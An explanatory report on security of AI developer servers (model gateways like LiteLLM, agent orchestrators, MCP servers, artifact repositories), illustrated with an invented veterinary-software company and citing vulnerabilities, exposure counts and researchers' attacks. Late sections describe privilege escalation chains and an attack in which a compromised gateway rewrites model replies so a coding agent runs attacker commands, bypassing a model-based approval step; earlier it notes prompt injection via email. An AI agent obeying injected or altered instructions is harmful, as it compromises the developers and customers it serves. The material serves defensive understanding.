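# Security of AI developer toolchains: model gateways, agent orchestrators and artifact repositories

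## The servers behind AI development and what each one holds

An AI developer toolchain is the set of programs and servers an organisation uses to build, test and run software that uses AI models. It relies largely on three kinds of server. A model gateway sits between an organisation's applications and the models they use. It stores the access keys, routes requests and records usage. An agent orchestrator lets people build and run agents or workflows that call models, tools and code. An agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step. An artifact repository stores packages, container images (applications bundled with what they need to run) or models, and supplies them to builds and deployments.

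Attackers targeted model gateways, agent orchestrators and artifact repositories in 2026. These servers hold passwords for other systems, run code, and distribute files that other machines install on trust, so the damage from a break-in can spread well beyond the server.

The example throughout is an invented company, Pellworth, which sells appointment software to veterinary clinics and employs about forty developers. Pellworth runs its servers, so it is their operator. The maker of each product is whoever writes and publishes the software.

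### Morning: a request passes through the gateway

A Pellworth developer is testing a feature that turns a vet's dictated notes into a short visit summary. Her application sends the notes to the company's gateway, which runs LiteLLM, an open-source product from BerriAI. LiteLLM gives applications a single address for more than a hundred model providers. It accepts each request in OpenAI's API format, forwards it to the chosen model's provider and returns the answer in the same format, so Pellworth can change providers without rewriting its applications. Kong AI Gateway and Envoy AI Gateway do a similar job.

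The gateway needs a provider key to forward requests to a model company. This key is a secret that lets whoever holds it use the company's service at the key owner's expense. Pellworth has accounts with three model companies, and the gateway holds a key for each. The developer never sees these keys. She has a virtual key that works only at the gateway, and an administrator can restrict it to certain models, a budget and a rate of requests.

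The master key is the gateway's administrator secret and can create all the virtual keys. An ordinary-looking virtual key can be nearly as powerful. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, a key that belongs to an administrator's account has all of that role's management rights unless someone restricts the key itself. If Pellworth's administrator pastes an unrestricted key from that account into a test script, the script can also create users and keys.

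The gateway also keeps records. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* lists database tables for users, teams, budgets, virtual keys and model settings, plus a log entry for each request with its time, cost, model and key. By default, LiteLLM doesn't log the text of prompts and replies, but a team has good reason to turn that option on when debugging. A cache, which saves answers to avoid paying twice for the same question, also stores prompts and replies.

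According to LiteLLM's security FAQ, the product encrypts provider keys in its database but leaves logs and cached text readable. It derives the encryption key from a separate secret that the operator should set at the start, or from the master key if the operator never set one. Nobody at Pellworth set one, so someone with the master key and a copy of the database could recover all three provider keys. The cache is outside that database, in a separate store or on the server's disk, and anyone who got into it could read any clinic's notes it held at the time.

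The gateway accepts requests from anyone who presents a valid key, and what it may do depends on how Pellworth set it up. The security company Wiz, in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, describes the problem as credential concentration. A single LiteLLM server can hold keys for every model provider it routes to, and may also have permissions in the operator's cloud account and connections to internal tools.

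### Midday: an agent runs on the orchestrator

Pellworth's support team has an agent that reads incoming email, looks up the clinic's account and drafts a reply. A colleague built it in Langflow, an orchestrator in which people join ready-made components into a workflow in the browser. Flowise and n8n are similar products.

The agent needs a login for the mailbox, access to the customer database and a virtual key for the gateway. Langflow can encrypt and store these credentials or keep a reference to a secret held elsewhere. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* warns that deleting a stored key from the orchestrator leaves it valid at the service that issued it. If Pellworth suspects a theft, it has to cancel the key at each service.

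Like the gateway, the orchestrator stores credentials, but its purpose is to run code. Langflow's *Security* calls the product a "code execution platform", in which developers write Python that has full access to the server process, its files and its network. Langflow does not isolate users from one another within a single process. Its access controls exist for convenience, and the maker leaves the operator to separate users. In practice, a colleague who is allowed to write code on Pellworth's orchestrator can access much the same things as the orchestrator itself.

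From version 1.13.2, Langflow by default lets only administrators write or edit component code, according to its *Block custom components*. Other users can still use most built-in components. An operator can restore the old behaviour with one setting. Code written by administrators still runs with the permissions of the server process.

The orchestrator's security depends on its authors and, to some extent, on the input it processes. Pellworth's agent, for example, acts on email from strangers. Wiz points out that agents are meant to accept outside input and act on it, so an outsider can hide instructions in that input, which the model may follow. How much harm this can do depends on the agent's tools. An intruder can do far less with an agent that can only draft replies than with one that can run commands.

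### MCP servers: how the agent reaches its tools

The agent looks up accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models discover and use outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for the custom connection developers had to write for each data source. Anthropic owned the project alone until December 2025, when MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

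An MCP server is a program that connects AI applications to one tool or data source through a standard interface. Anthropic says such servers let an assistant use outside services, read data and perform actions on a user's behalf. Pellworth's MCP server offers two operations, "find a clinic" and "list its recent invoices". It stores the database password so that the agent doesn't need to hold it.

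That arrangement limits the agent only if the MCP server's database login is limited too. If a developer gave the server a login that can change every table, an intruder on the server could use it to do the same, even though the server exposes only two operations. LiteLLM can also put MCP servers behind the gateway, so that the same virtual keys give access to both models and tools. This simplifies administration, but a stolen gateway key may then also give access to Pellworth's internal tools.

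### Afternoon: a build draws on the repository

Pellworth's build server assembles the new version of the application. The code depends on several hundred open-source packages, all of which the server requests from the company's artifact repository. Pellworth uses JFrog Artifactory; Google Artifact Registry and Sonatype Nexus Repository are well-known alternatives.

JFrog's *Repository Management* describes several types of repository. A local repository stores what the company makes itself. A remote repository is a caching proxy for a public source. It fetches a copy of a package on the first request and uses that copy for later requests. A virtual repository combines many local and remote repositories under one address, so a build needs only that address. Google Cloud's standard, remote and virtual modes correspond closely to these types.

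The repository accepts files from the public sources it copies and from people with permission to upload. More importantly, Pellworth's build server installs whatever the repository supplies under the right name and version, and some packages run their own code during installation. Anyone who can supply files to the repository can therefore indirectly run code on every machine that installs them. An attack that reaches its victims through software they trust is called a supply-chain compromise, and a company's own repository is one of several places where one can start.

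The build also picks up a small model that Pellworth trained to flag urgent appointments. Pellworth keeps it in MLflow, a model registry, which is an artifact repository for trained models and the records of how they were made. MLflow numbers each version, links it to the training run that produced it, and lets people attach an alias, a movable label such as "champion", to any version. Pellworth's production system loads the version labelled "champion", so anyone with permission to move that label can change the model that clinics use without changing the application's code.

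### Inference servers, and telling the servers apart

Some clinics' contracts forbid Pellworth from sending their notes to an outside company. For these clinics, Pellworth runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, on its own machine. An inference server is the program that loads such a model and answers requests. Ollama and vLLM are two widely used inference servers, and GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* lists both among the tools "quickly becoming part of the modern developer stack".

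A gateway forwards requests to an inference server as it would to any other destination. LiteLLM's sample settings assign the names of commercial OpenAI models to a Llama 2 model running under Ollama, so a developer may not know whose machine is processing a request. The inference server needs no provider key for its own model, but it has access to every prompt it answers and runs on expensive hardware that an outsider might want to use without paying.

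Product labels are a poor guide to what a server does because the products overlap. Gateways now give access to agents, and orchestrators store model keys. The servers are easier to tell apart by what breaks when each one stops. If Pellworth's gateway goes down, every application that depends on it loses its models. If the orchestrator goes down, the support agent stops but the appointment software keeps working. If the repository goes down, software already running is unaffected, but nobody can build or deploy a new version.

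### Why developers set them up in an afternoon

Pellworth's gateway began as an experiment by a developer who wanted to compare two models. The developer started the LiteLLM server with a single command from its documentation. The software was free, so no purchase went through a manager or the security team. A month later, four applications depended on the gateway.

Settings that are reasonable for one person experimenting on a laptop can survive into shared use. Langflow, for example, has an automatic login mode that lets anyone who can reach the server act as its administrator. Langflow's official packages now require a password by default, so they no longer fit Wiz's description of Langflow as one of the many AI tools, along with Flowise and Ollama, that ship without authentication. But an operator's explicit older setting overrides the new default, so an orchestrator installed in a hurry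 in 2025 may still admit everyone after an upgrade.

Other components come bundled with third-party software, without anybody choosing them. Among organisations that run their own models, 68% get at least some of them through third-party software, and 18% get them only that way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026). Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* concludes that some of these organisations may not fully realise what they are operating.

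### How common this software is

The most cited figures come from that Wiz report, which draws on configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments throughout 2025. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of them and managed AI services, which a cloud company runs for the customer, in 81%. At least 57% of organisations had deployed self-hosted agent technology, 63% hosted models themselves, and at least 80% of environments had MCP servers.

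Wiz treats these percentages as lower bounds for the environments it observed, not as a measure of worldwide adoption. "Self-hosted AI software" is a broad category, and none of the percentages isolates model gateways or artifact repositories. The 90% figure supports the claim that most companies in the cloud have some self-hosted AI software to maintain, but it doesn't show how many have a Pellworth-style gateway.

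The data are also a year old, and use of MCP has grown substantially since. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of the MCP development kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Download counts exaggerate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. But *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users also rose, reaching 98 times their January level in August 2026.

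### The security terms

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of a known software flaw. The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record per flaw, built from contributions by organisations around the world, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem. Many flaws also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with 9 or more counted as critical. The score estimates how bad a flaw could be, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

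The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains it and sets repair deadlines for federal agencies. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced a uniform approach with a risk-based one, directing agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and allowing them to defer the rest. Pellworth, a private company, does not have to follow the list, but it can use it to decide which of a hundred pending updates to install tonight.

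Three classes of flaw recur in the advisories about these servers. Remote code execution lets an outsider run commands of their choice on a server, and generally read or do whatever the server program can. SQL injection lets text from a user become part of a database command; on a gateway, that database holds the keys. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an outsider make a server send requests of their choice to places only the server can reach.

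One such place is the metadata service, the internal address from which a cloud machine gets its temporary credentials. Pellworth's orchestrator runs on a cloud machine with permission to read the storage where clinics upload documents. The outsider cannot contact that machine's metadata service directly, but the orchestrator can. An SSRF flaw might therefore let the outsider get credentials for the document store without logging in to the orchestrator, unless the cloud's own protections block the request.

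A honeypot is a decoy server set up to record attacks. Wiz ran honeypots for LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and other AI services and published 90 days of observations. Honeypots are good for seeing what intruders try first, but they are a weaker guide to losses because they have no real customers and no business depends on them.

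## What it means for a server to be exposed, and how many are

A server is exposed if someone outside the organisation can reach it, even if it requires a login. In headlines, "exposed" often means that an outsider could misuse the server, which mixes up four conditions: being reachable from outside, identifiable by a scanner, usable without a login, and vulnerable to a known flaw. A server can meet each of these conditions without meeting the next. Published counts measure different conditions, so readers can easily mistake a count of login pages for a count of unprotected servers.

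### The four conditions

A server is reachable if it replies to a connection from outside its network. If Pellworth's developer gave the gateway a public address so that colleagues could use it from home, anyone on the internet could also connect to it.

A scanner that finds a server may still be unable to tell what it is. Some servers reply properly only to requests that include their hostname as well as their numerical address. In *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a study by the internet-mapping company Censys, 38.5% of the MCP services were of this kind, and a scanner using only numerical addresses would have missed them. An open port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections, is not enough to identify an AI server, so *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counted one only if it gave a reply typical of the software and there was evidence of a model.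 The study confirmed one Ollama server among the routers and similar devices it covered on IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. IPv6 has too many addresses for a scanner to try them all, so servers reachable only through IPv6 may go uncounted.

A scanner can also identify a server that it cannot use. Open WebUI, a chat interface for models, is easy to recognise from its page title, but it normally requires an account. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers on the internet, 24 of which had no authentication.

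A server can be open to anyone without having a software flaw. Ollama has no built-in login. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine, but operators often change that setting, according to the security research group Zenity Labs. Even a fully updated Ollama server on a public address then accepts requests from anyone, and no CVE describes the problem because the software is working as designed.

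Even a server with a strong password can have a flaw in its login check. In April 2026, LiteLLM fixed one that let strangers past the check on the gateway's MCP connection. Wiz's honeypots recorded an attack using the flaw on 7 July, a day before the CVE appeared, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). The update had been available for ten weeks, but an operator checking the CVE list that day would not have found the flaw.

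Whether a server is vulnerable to a known flaw also depends on when it is checked. Marr sampled installations of one AI tool and found serious known flaws in over 90% of them. A week later, researchers had found another flaw, which left every installation vulnerable.

### Four cases that test the definition

Even if Pellworth's orchestrator is on the office network and has no public address, an outsider may be able to reach it through an employee's browser. When an employee opens a malicious web page, the page can make the browser send requests to the orchestrator. A flaw in Langflow worked this way. If the orchestrator accepts the requests, it is exposed for as long as the page stays open, but an internet scan would not count it.

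A gateway whose master key is the example printed in the setup guide is harder to classify. It technically has a login, because it rejects visitors who supply no key, but anyone can find the key in the guide. A better test is whether access requires a secret that only insiders know, and this gateway fails it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found a similar weakness in MCP servers whose access tokens were predictable or blank.

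A decoy is also exposed, and may meet all four conditions, because its owner wants attackers to find a weak server. It belongs in a count of reachable addresses but not in a count of organisations at risk, though a scanner often cannot distinguish it from a real server.

Finally, Pellworth's artifact repository may download packages from public sources but accept no connections from outside. It is not exposed, because an outsider cannot send it a request. The outsider controls only the responses to the repository's own requests, but that can be enough for a supply-chain compromise. An organisation with no exposed servers can therefore still be broken into.

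### How researchers count servers

Censys, Shodan and FOFA continually connect to addresses across the internet and keep searchable records of the replies. Companies, governments and researchers use these records to find and repair weak systems and to track attackers' servers, according to the paper *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025). To count a product, a researcher searches for its usual port, page title or typical reply. Some companies also build a probe for a single product, as Censys did for its *Ollama Drama* (2025).

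Many of the candidates the search finds turn out to be something else or to have gone offline. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate MCP servers from FOFA and Shodan for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They sent each one the protocol's standard opening message, and only 7,973 replied as a live MCP server should, so the search results alone would have given a count more than three times as high. Two researchers then checked 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one mistake.

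### Model gateways and the problem of decoys

The best-documented count of gateways comes from Wiz. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways (9.6%) accepted the example master key from the setup guide. Wiz found the gateways through Shodan in February 2026, according to *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026). Of the 294, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key, and the other 103 still had the example key.

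The remaining 2,780 gateways rejected the example key, but they may still be vulnerable. Shriki also reports that the flaw in the MCP login check was exploitable on hundreds of public gateways, and changing the master key doesn't fix that flaw.

Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 LiteLLM servers. It believes that most were honeypots or test systems and that this total should not be compared with February's. Censys data support that view. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers rose 97% in the nine months to July. A popular product could plausibly double its users in that time, but growth in use is a poor explanation for a 28-fold rise in six months. The Hacker News concluded in September that there was no current figure, so the 9.6% describes February only.

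Scanning companies try to filter out decoys, but their filters probably miss some and wrongly exclude some real systems, as *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) points out in a study of industrial equipment. Some clues that work for factory controllers fail for AI software. In *Time-to-Lie* (2024), Shodan's decoy detector flagged many supposed controllers because they were in the cloud, an odd place for a machine that runs factory equipment. Real AI gateways are often in the cloud, so a cloud location is little evidence that a gateway is a decoy.

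A few decoys are easy to recognize because they offer too much, though a less tempting one might pass as real. Censys found an MCP server that identified itself as a corporate production system and offered a database configuration and what looked like many API keys. None of the data seemed genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was most likely a honeypot or a test.

Decoys can distort percentages as well as totals. Those who run decoy gateways, as Wiz does, have a reason to make them look easy to enter. If many decoys accept the example key, the share of weak gateways will look larger than it is among real gateways.

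### What "2% behind a login" measures

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests. Mysterium sells a VPN service. Like Wiz, Censys and most other companies that publish such counts, it is a security business that gets good publicity from an alarming figure.

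The bigger problem is that the 2% measures HTTP authentication gates, where a web server demands credentials before it returns anything. Many AI products instead return an ordinary page with a login form, or show a public status page and require a key for everything else. A test that looks only for an HTTP gate would count all of these as unprotected. Nearly all of the Open WebUI servers Marr found had some form of authentication, but a product with a login form could score close to zero on such a test. The figure therefore doesn't support the claim that 98% of the endpoints were open.

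### Inference servers and orchestrators

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest academic count, 320,102 services from 15 products in FOFA's records on 20 April 2025. Almost half, 155,423, were Ollama. The total also includes 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool with many uses besides language models.

Hou and colleagues then sent requests without credentials to a sample of servers for most of the products. Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, ran a separate study that also covered two orchestrators.

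| Product | Replied without a login (Hou and colleagues) | Usable without a login (Marr) |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 309 of 384 sampled | 1,652 of more than 5,200 |
| Open WebUI | 2 of 381 sampled | 24 of more than 12,000 |
| vLLM | 10 of 362 sampled | not reported |
| Flowise | not tested | 92 of more than 2,650 |
| Langflow | not tested | 25 of more than 300 |

Hou and colleagues' result for Ollama is 80% and Marr's is about 31%, partly because their tests differed. Hou and colleagues counted a server if any of the functions they tried replied, and text generation replied on only 57% of their sample. Marr sent a one-word prompt to servers that listed a model and counted the ones that answered. The samples also differed, because Marr searched public records of website certificates for servers with names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Someone who has given a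 server a proper name and certificate may be more likely to have secured it.

A low rate doesn't prove that a product has a good login, because some of the servers counted as vLLM that didn't respond may have been offline or running something else.

The number of exposed Ollama servers also depends on how long researchers watch. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity. longform.social (2026) put the number visible on a single day, 11 May 2026, at roughly 25,000 to 30,000. The dates and methods differ, but much of the gap is probably due to short-lived servers accumulating in the 293-day total.

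Some machines may have been counted more than once, because home internet providers often change their customers' addresses. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts on telecoms networks, which include these providers. Conversely, Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name that shared two addresses. They attribute this to automated hosting from templates, but a decoy could produce the same pattern.

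Growth figures are more useful when one company repeats its own count. Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Its count for Langflow rose 169% in nine months. This is good evidence that exposure is increasing, though an increase in decoys would also raise the figures. Neither total measures how many servers anyone could use without a login.

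### MCP servers

Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026. One address accounted for 177 services, probably because it passed requests to many servers behind it. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000. Censys had begun collecting the data only on 24 April, so much of that increase may come from servers that already existed but that its new scanner had not yet found.

Estimates of how many MCP servers lack a login vary widely. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the 7,973 live servers they studied offered tools to anyone. Another 29% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user sign in and grant a program limited access to an account.

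Padilla's figure is much higher, with 91.8% of 414 servers lacking OAuth. But a server without OAuth may still require a token or key. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study also lacked OAuth. On 21 July 2026, Padilla also found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla's servers therefore look worse than Zhou and colleagues' on OAuth but better on requiring some form of login. The 414 also exclude servers that refused every test message, which probably leaves out some of the best protected.

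Padilla scanned four times in July and confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 464 found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It could be, but a careful team that shuts down its test servers every evening would produce the same result.

### Who owns a server, and what is on it

An internet address usually identifies a network but seldom the organisation using it. Amazon's networks carried 22.4% of the MCP services that Censys counted, and most of those presumably belonged to Amazon's customers. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of the Ollama hosts in its data, depending on the method. Researchers who find a dangerous server may therefore not know whom to warn, and they cannot convert a count of addresses into a count of companies.

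A server's list of functions does not prove that they work. Censys found about 90 MCP servers offering tools whose names suggested they would run commands for a visitor. It did not test them, because that could have meant running commands on a stranger's machine. Some may have been demonstrations or required a further password.

Among the models on the Ollama servers that Marr examined, 518 were connections to well-known commercial models, which a stranger could have used at someone else's expense. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reported that a security researcher had found thousands of open machine-learning tools, some at large technology companies. The exposed data could include models and their training data. None of these studies counts artifact repositories separately.

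Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the MCP servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which its operator had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

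## Model gateways: one server that holds every key

When a Pellworth developer sends a vet's notes to the gateway, the text travels over two encrypted connections, one from the application to the gateway and one from the gateway to the model company. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway has the notes in plain text between the two.

Network encryption therefore does not protect against an intruder on the gateway itself. The provider keys are exposed in the same way, because the gateway must attach a working key to every request. It has to be able to read every key at any time, and anyone who takes control of it can read them too.

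### What the keys and the database are worth

A virtual key can inherit access to tools as well as management rights. According to LiteLLM, a key with no tool list of its own gets its team's tools unless an administrator turns on a stricter setting. If Pellworth has put its invoice tool behind the gateway, a developer who creates a key for a small test script may unknowingly give the script access to clinics' invoices.

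The master key is the administrator's credential. Setting it also turns on authentication, as The Hacker News points out. Pellworth never set a separate encryption secret, so its master key also encrypts the stored provider keys. LiteLLM warns that encrypted data becomes unrecoverable if the encryption secret changes. If Pellworth simply replaced a leaked master key, the gateway could no longer read the provider keys, and someone would have to enter them again. Pellworth should replace the provider keys after a leak anyway, but an administrator who changed the master key without knowing this could cut off every application during an emergency.

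Encrypting the database helps against a thief who gets only a copy of it, for example from a lost backup. It does little against someone who can run commands on the server, because the secret that unlocks the database is on the same machine. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what such an intruder could reach:

- the master key, the encryption secret and the database password
- every provider key, including any that the operator left in plain text in a settings file
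- the tokens and passwords for tools and agents connected through the gateway
- the prompts, the replies and whatever logs the gateway keeps

A break-in at Pellworth's gateway would expose three provider accounts, the invoice tool's token and the traffic of four applications, far more than a break-in at any one of those applications.

### How outsiders get in

LiteLLM is the best-documented case. Shriki reports that Wiz found it in about a third of the cloud environments it monitors. Several research teams examined its code in 2026 and found problems that differ in their cause and in the intruder's starting point.

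| Way in | What the intruder needs first | LiteLLM versions at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No master key | A connection to the gateway | Before 1.82.0 |
| Example master key | The key from the setup guide | Any, until the operator changes the key |
| SQL injection (CVE-2026-42208) | A connection to the gateway | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 |
| MCP test functions (CVE-2026-42271) | A login, or the Starlette flaw | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 |
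| Ordinary user to administrator (Obsidian's three flaws) | An ordinary user's key | Before 1.83.14 |
| MCP login bypass (CVE-2026-59822) | A connection to the gateway, and tools open to all users | Before 1.84.0 |

### A missing or well-known master key

Before version 1.82.0, a LiteLLM gateway started without a master key did not authenticate callers and gave all of them full administrator rights. A developer testing it alone on a laptop would not notice. If the developer later gave the gateway a public address, a stranger could manage it without credentials.

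LiteLLM changed that behaviour, but updating does not protect operators who keep the example master key. The Hacker News reports that, as of 9 September 2026, the setup guide still used that key, above a comment telling operators to replace it before any real use, which they can do without upgrading. Wiz's February scan found that nearly one in ten public gateways accepted the example key, which suggests that many operators skip the comment.

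In tests, Shriki and a colleague at Wiz found two ways an intruder with administrator rights on LiteLLM could do more than run up a bill. Administrators can upload Python code as a guardrail, a check that the gateway runs on prompts or replies, and on older versions that code could take over the whole gateway process. Administrators can also set up a route that forwards requests to any address they choose. The gateway didn't block internal addresses, so the researchers could reach the metadata service and obtain the machine's cloud credentials.

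The forwarding route has no CVE and no fix, because the maker treats administrators as trusted. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using it against a real company. Through this route, an attacker with the example master key can reach more than the model accounts, since the cloud credentials may also open storage and databases unrelated to AI.

Optional settings created other ways past the login. LiteLLM disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-35030, that affected only gateways where the operator had turned on login with signed tokens from a company's own identity system, an option that is off by default. *Race Against The Patch*, by the security research company STAR Labs, describes another case, in LiteLLM version 1.82.3. An operator could set the gateway to keep working while its database was unavailable, and the gateway then treated callers it couldn't check as administrators. STAR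 Labs was preparing for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, whose organisers ruled this attack out because it required an unusual setting, but operators who used that setting would still have been at risk.

### SQL injection before login

The gateway checks a virtual key by looking it up in the database. In the affected versions, one of these lookups inserted the caller's text into the database command, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). Developers usually pass such text separately so that the database can treat it only as data.

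The flaw was in the login check, so an attacker could reach it without a valid key. GitLab says an attacker could read the gateway's database, and perhaps modify it, to gain access to the gateway and the credentials it manages.

If the operator had set a strong, separate encryption secret, someone who stole a copy of the database got the provider keys only in encrypted form. Without a separate secret, the gateway's encryption secret came from the master key, so a thief could decrypt the provider keys if the operator had kept the example master key from the setup guide. Request logs were readable in either case.

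Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, write in *Security Update* that someone reported the flaw through the product's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. They fixed it in version 1.83.7 and then published an advisory. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 8 May 2026 and gave federal agencies until 11 May to act, according to the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency.

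### Commands through the MCP test functions

An administrator connecting a new tool to the gateway will usually want to test the connection first. Some MCP servers run elsewhere and have a web address. Others are small programs that the gateway starts on its own machine, so testing one means running a command. In the affected versions of LiteLLM, a user of the test functions could choose that command.

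An outsider could run commands on the gateway without logging in by combining this flaw with one in Starlette, an open-source framework that handles web requests for LiteLLM and many other Python programs. The commands would have all the permissions of the LiteLLM process. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed the attack in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*. Before that, the flaw had looked like a risk only from people who already had a login.

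The Starlette flaw was that it used the site name in a web request to work out the request's full address without first checking that the name was well formed. A malformed name could therefore produce the wrong address, which matters if a program uses the address to decide whether to require a login. From version 1.0.1, Starlette checks the name and ignores a malformed one, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*.

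An operator who read only the first LiteLLM advisory could reasonably have delayed the update because all the gateway's users were colleagues. The advisory was accurate about LiteLLM's own code, but it left out a problem in another component that few operators would have known they had.

vLLM's server also uses Starlette, through the FastAPI framework, so a flaw of this kind can affect inference servers as well as gateways. The harm it does depends on how each program decides which requests need a login.

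### From ordinary user to administrator

A company that gives every developer a virtual key relies on the gateway to stop those developers, and anyone who steals one of their keys, from using administrator functions. Obsidian Security found three flaws in LiteLLM that together defeated this restriction.

The first flaw was in the handling of the list of functions that a key may use. The list was meant to restrict the key, but one part of the login check also treated it as permission, so the key could use a listed function even if its owner's role did not allow it. Ordinary users could write the list themselves when they created a key. The second flaw let users edit their own account record, including the field that stored their role. The third was in the feature that runs guardrail code. LiteLLM tried to confine that code to a few harmless operations, but the researchers found ways around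 the restrictions.

With all three, an ordinary user could become administrator and then run any command on the server. According to Obsidian, this was possible because each check relied on an earlier one to block unauthorized users. For example, the function that updated accounts did not check whether the caller was allowed to change a role, because only trusted callers were supposed to reach it.

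Obsidian reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. Five days later, BerriAI merged a first fix that restricted guardrail code to administrators. The full set of fixes arrived on 25 April in version 1.83.14. It took this long partly because every function that creates or changes keys lacked the same check, and the developers had to find each one.

STAR Labs researchers built attacks against four successive versions of LiteLLM, as updates kept breaking their work before the contest. Against version 1.83.7, they started with an ordinary user's key, as the contest rules required, and gained full control of the server. One of the weaknesses they used was in a fix for an earlier flaw. The fix checked a setting where users normally entered it, but not in a second place where the gateway also accepted it.

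Other flaws gave too much power to people with limited keys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes how CVE-2026-35029 let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration to read secret files from the server. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.83.0, but Palmer (2026) still reported it as a danger in October, in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. A batch of eleven LiteLLM advisories that month included a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its provider keys, according to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

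Even on an up-to-date gateway, an administrator can run programs on the server by adding an MCP server that the gateway starts locally. Obsidian confirmed this on version 1.88.0. STAR Labs quotes a comment in LiteLLM's code that calls this an "accepted residual risk" because only administrators can do it. Operators should therefore treat every administrator as having control of the machine.

### The MCP login bypass

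LiteLLM's MCP connection has its own login check because it must accept either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM is supposed to pass the outside token to that service's MCP server for checking.

When a credential failed LiteLLM's check, the gateway treated it as a token for another service and let the caller in with an empty identity, so any made-up text worked. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in September 2026, after Wiz's honeypots had recorded attacks.

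The empty identity gave an intruder access only to MCP servers that the operator had opened to all users. The intruder was not an administrator and could not simply read the provider keys. According to Shriki, LiteLLM's documentation recommends opening servers to all users for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. On a gateway with no servers open to all users, the bypass exposed very little. If Pellworth had opened its invoice tool to all users, assuming that "all" meant its own staff, a stranger could have looked up any clinic's invoices.

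### Reading prompts and altering replies

Stolen keys are the most familiar loss, because the owner is billed for their use. An intruder who controls the gateway can also read everything that passes through it. Obsidian notes that in companies this traffic includes source code, internal support tickets, customer data and passwords pasted into prompts.

The intruder can also change the traffic, which matters most for coding agents. A coding agent sends a model the task and the relevant files, and the model replies with an explanation and an instruction, such as to edit a file or run a command. The agent carries this out on the developer's machine, so if the intruder replaces the instruction, the agent carries out the replacement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that the agent cannot tell whether the gateway returned the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

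This differs from prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Pellworth's email agent is vulnerable to. A better-behaved model can resist prompt injection, but it can't prevent a change made after it has answered.

Obsidian demonstrated the attack with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after taking control of a LiteLLM gateway in a test setup. Claude Code was running in a mode in which a second model approves each action instead of the developer. When the test user typed a one-word greeting, the agent ran the researchers' command and gave them access to the developer's machine. The approval step did not stop the command because its traffic passed through the same gateway, where the researchers could alter it too.

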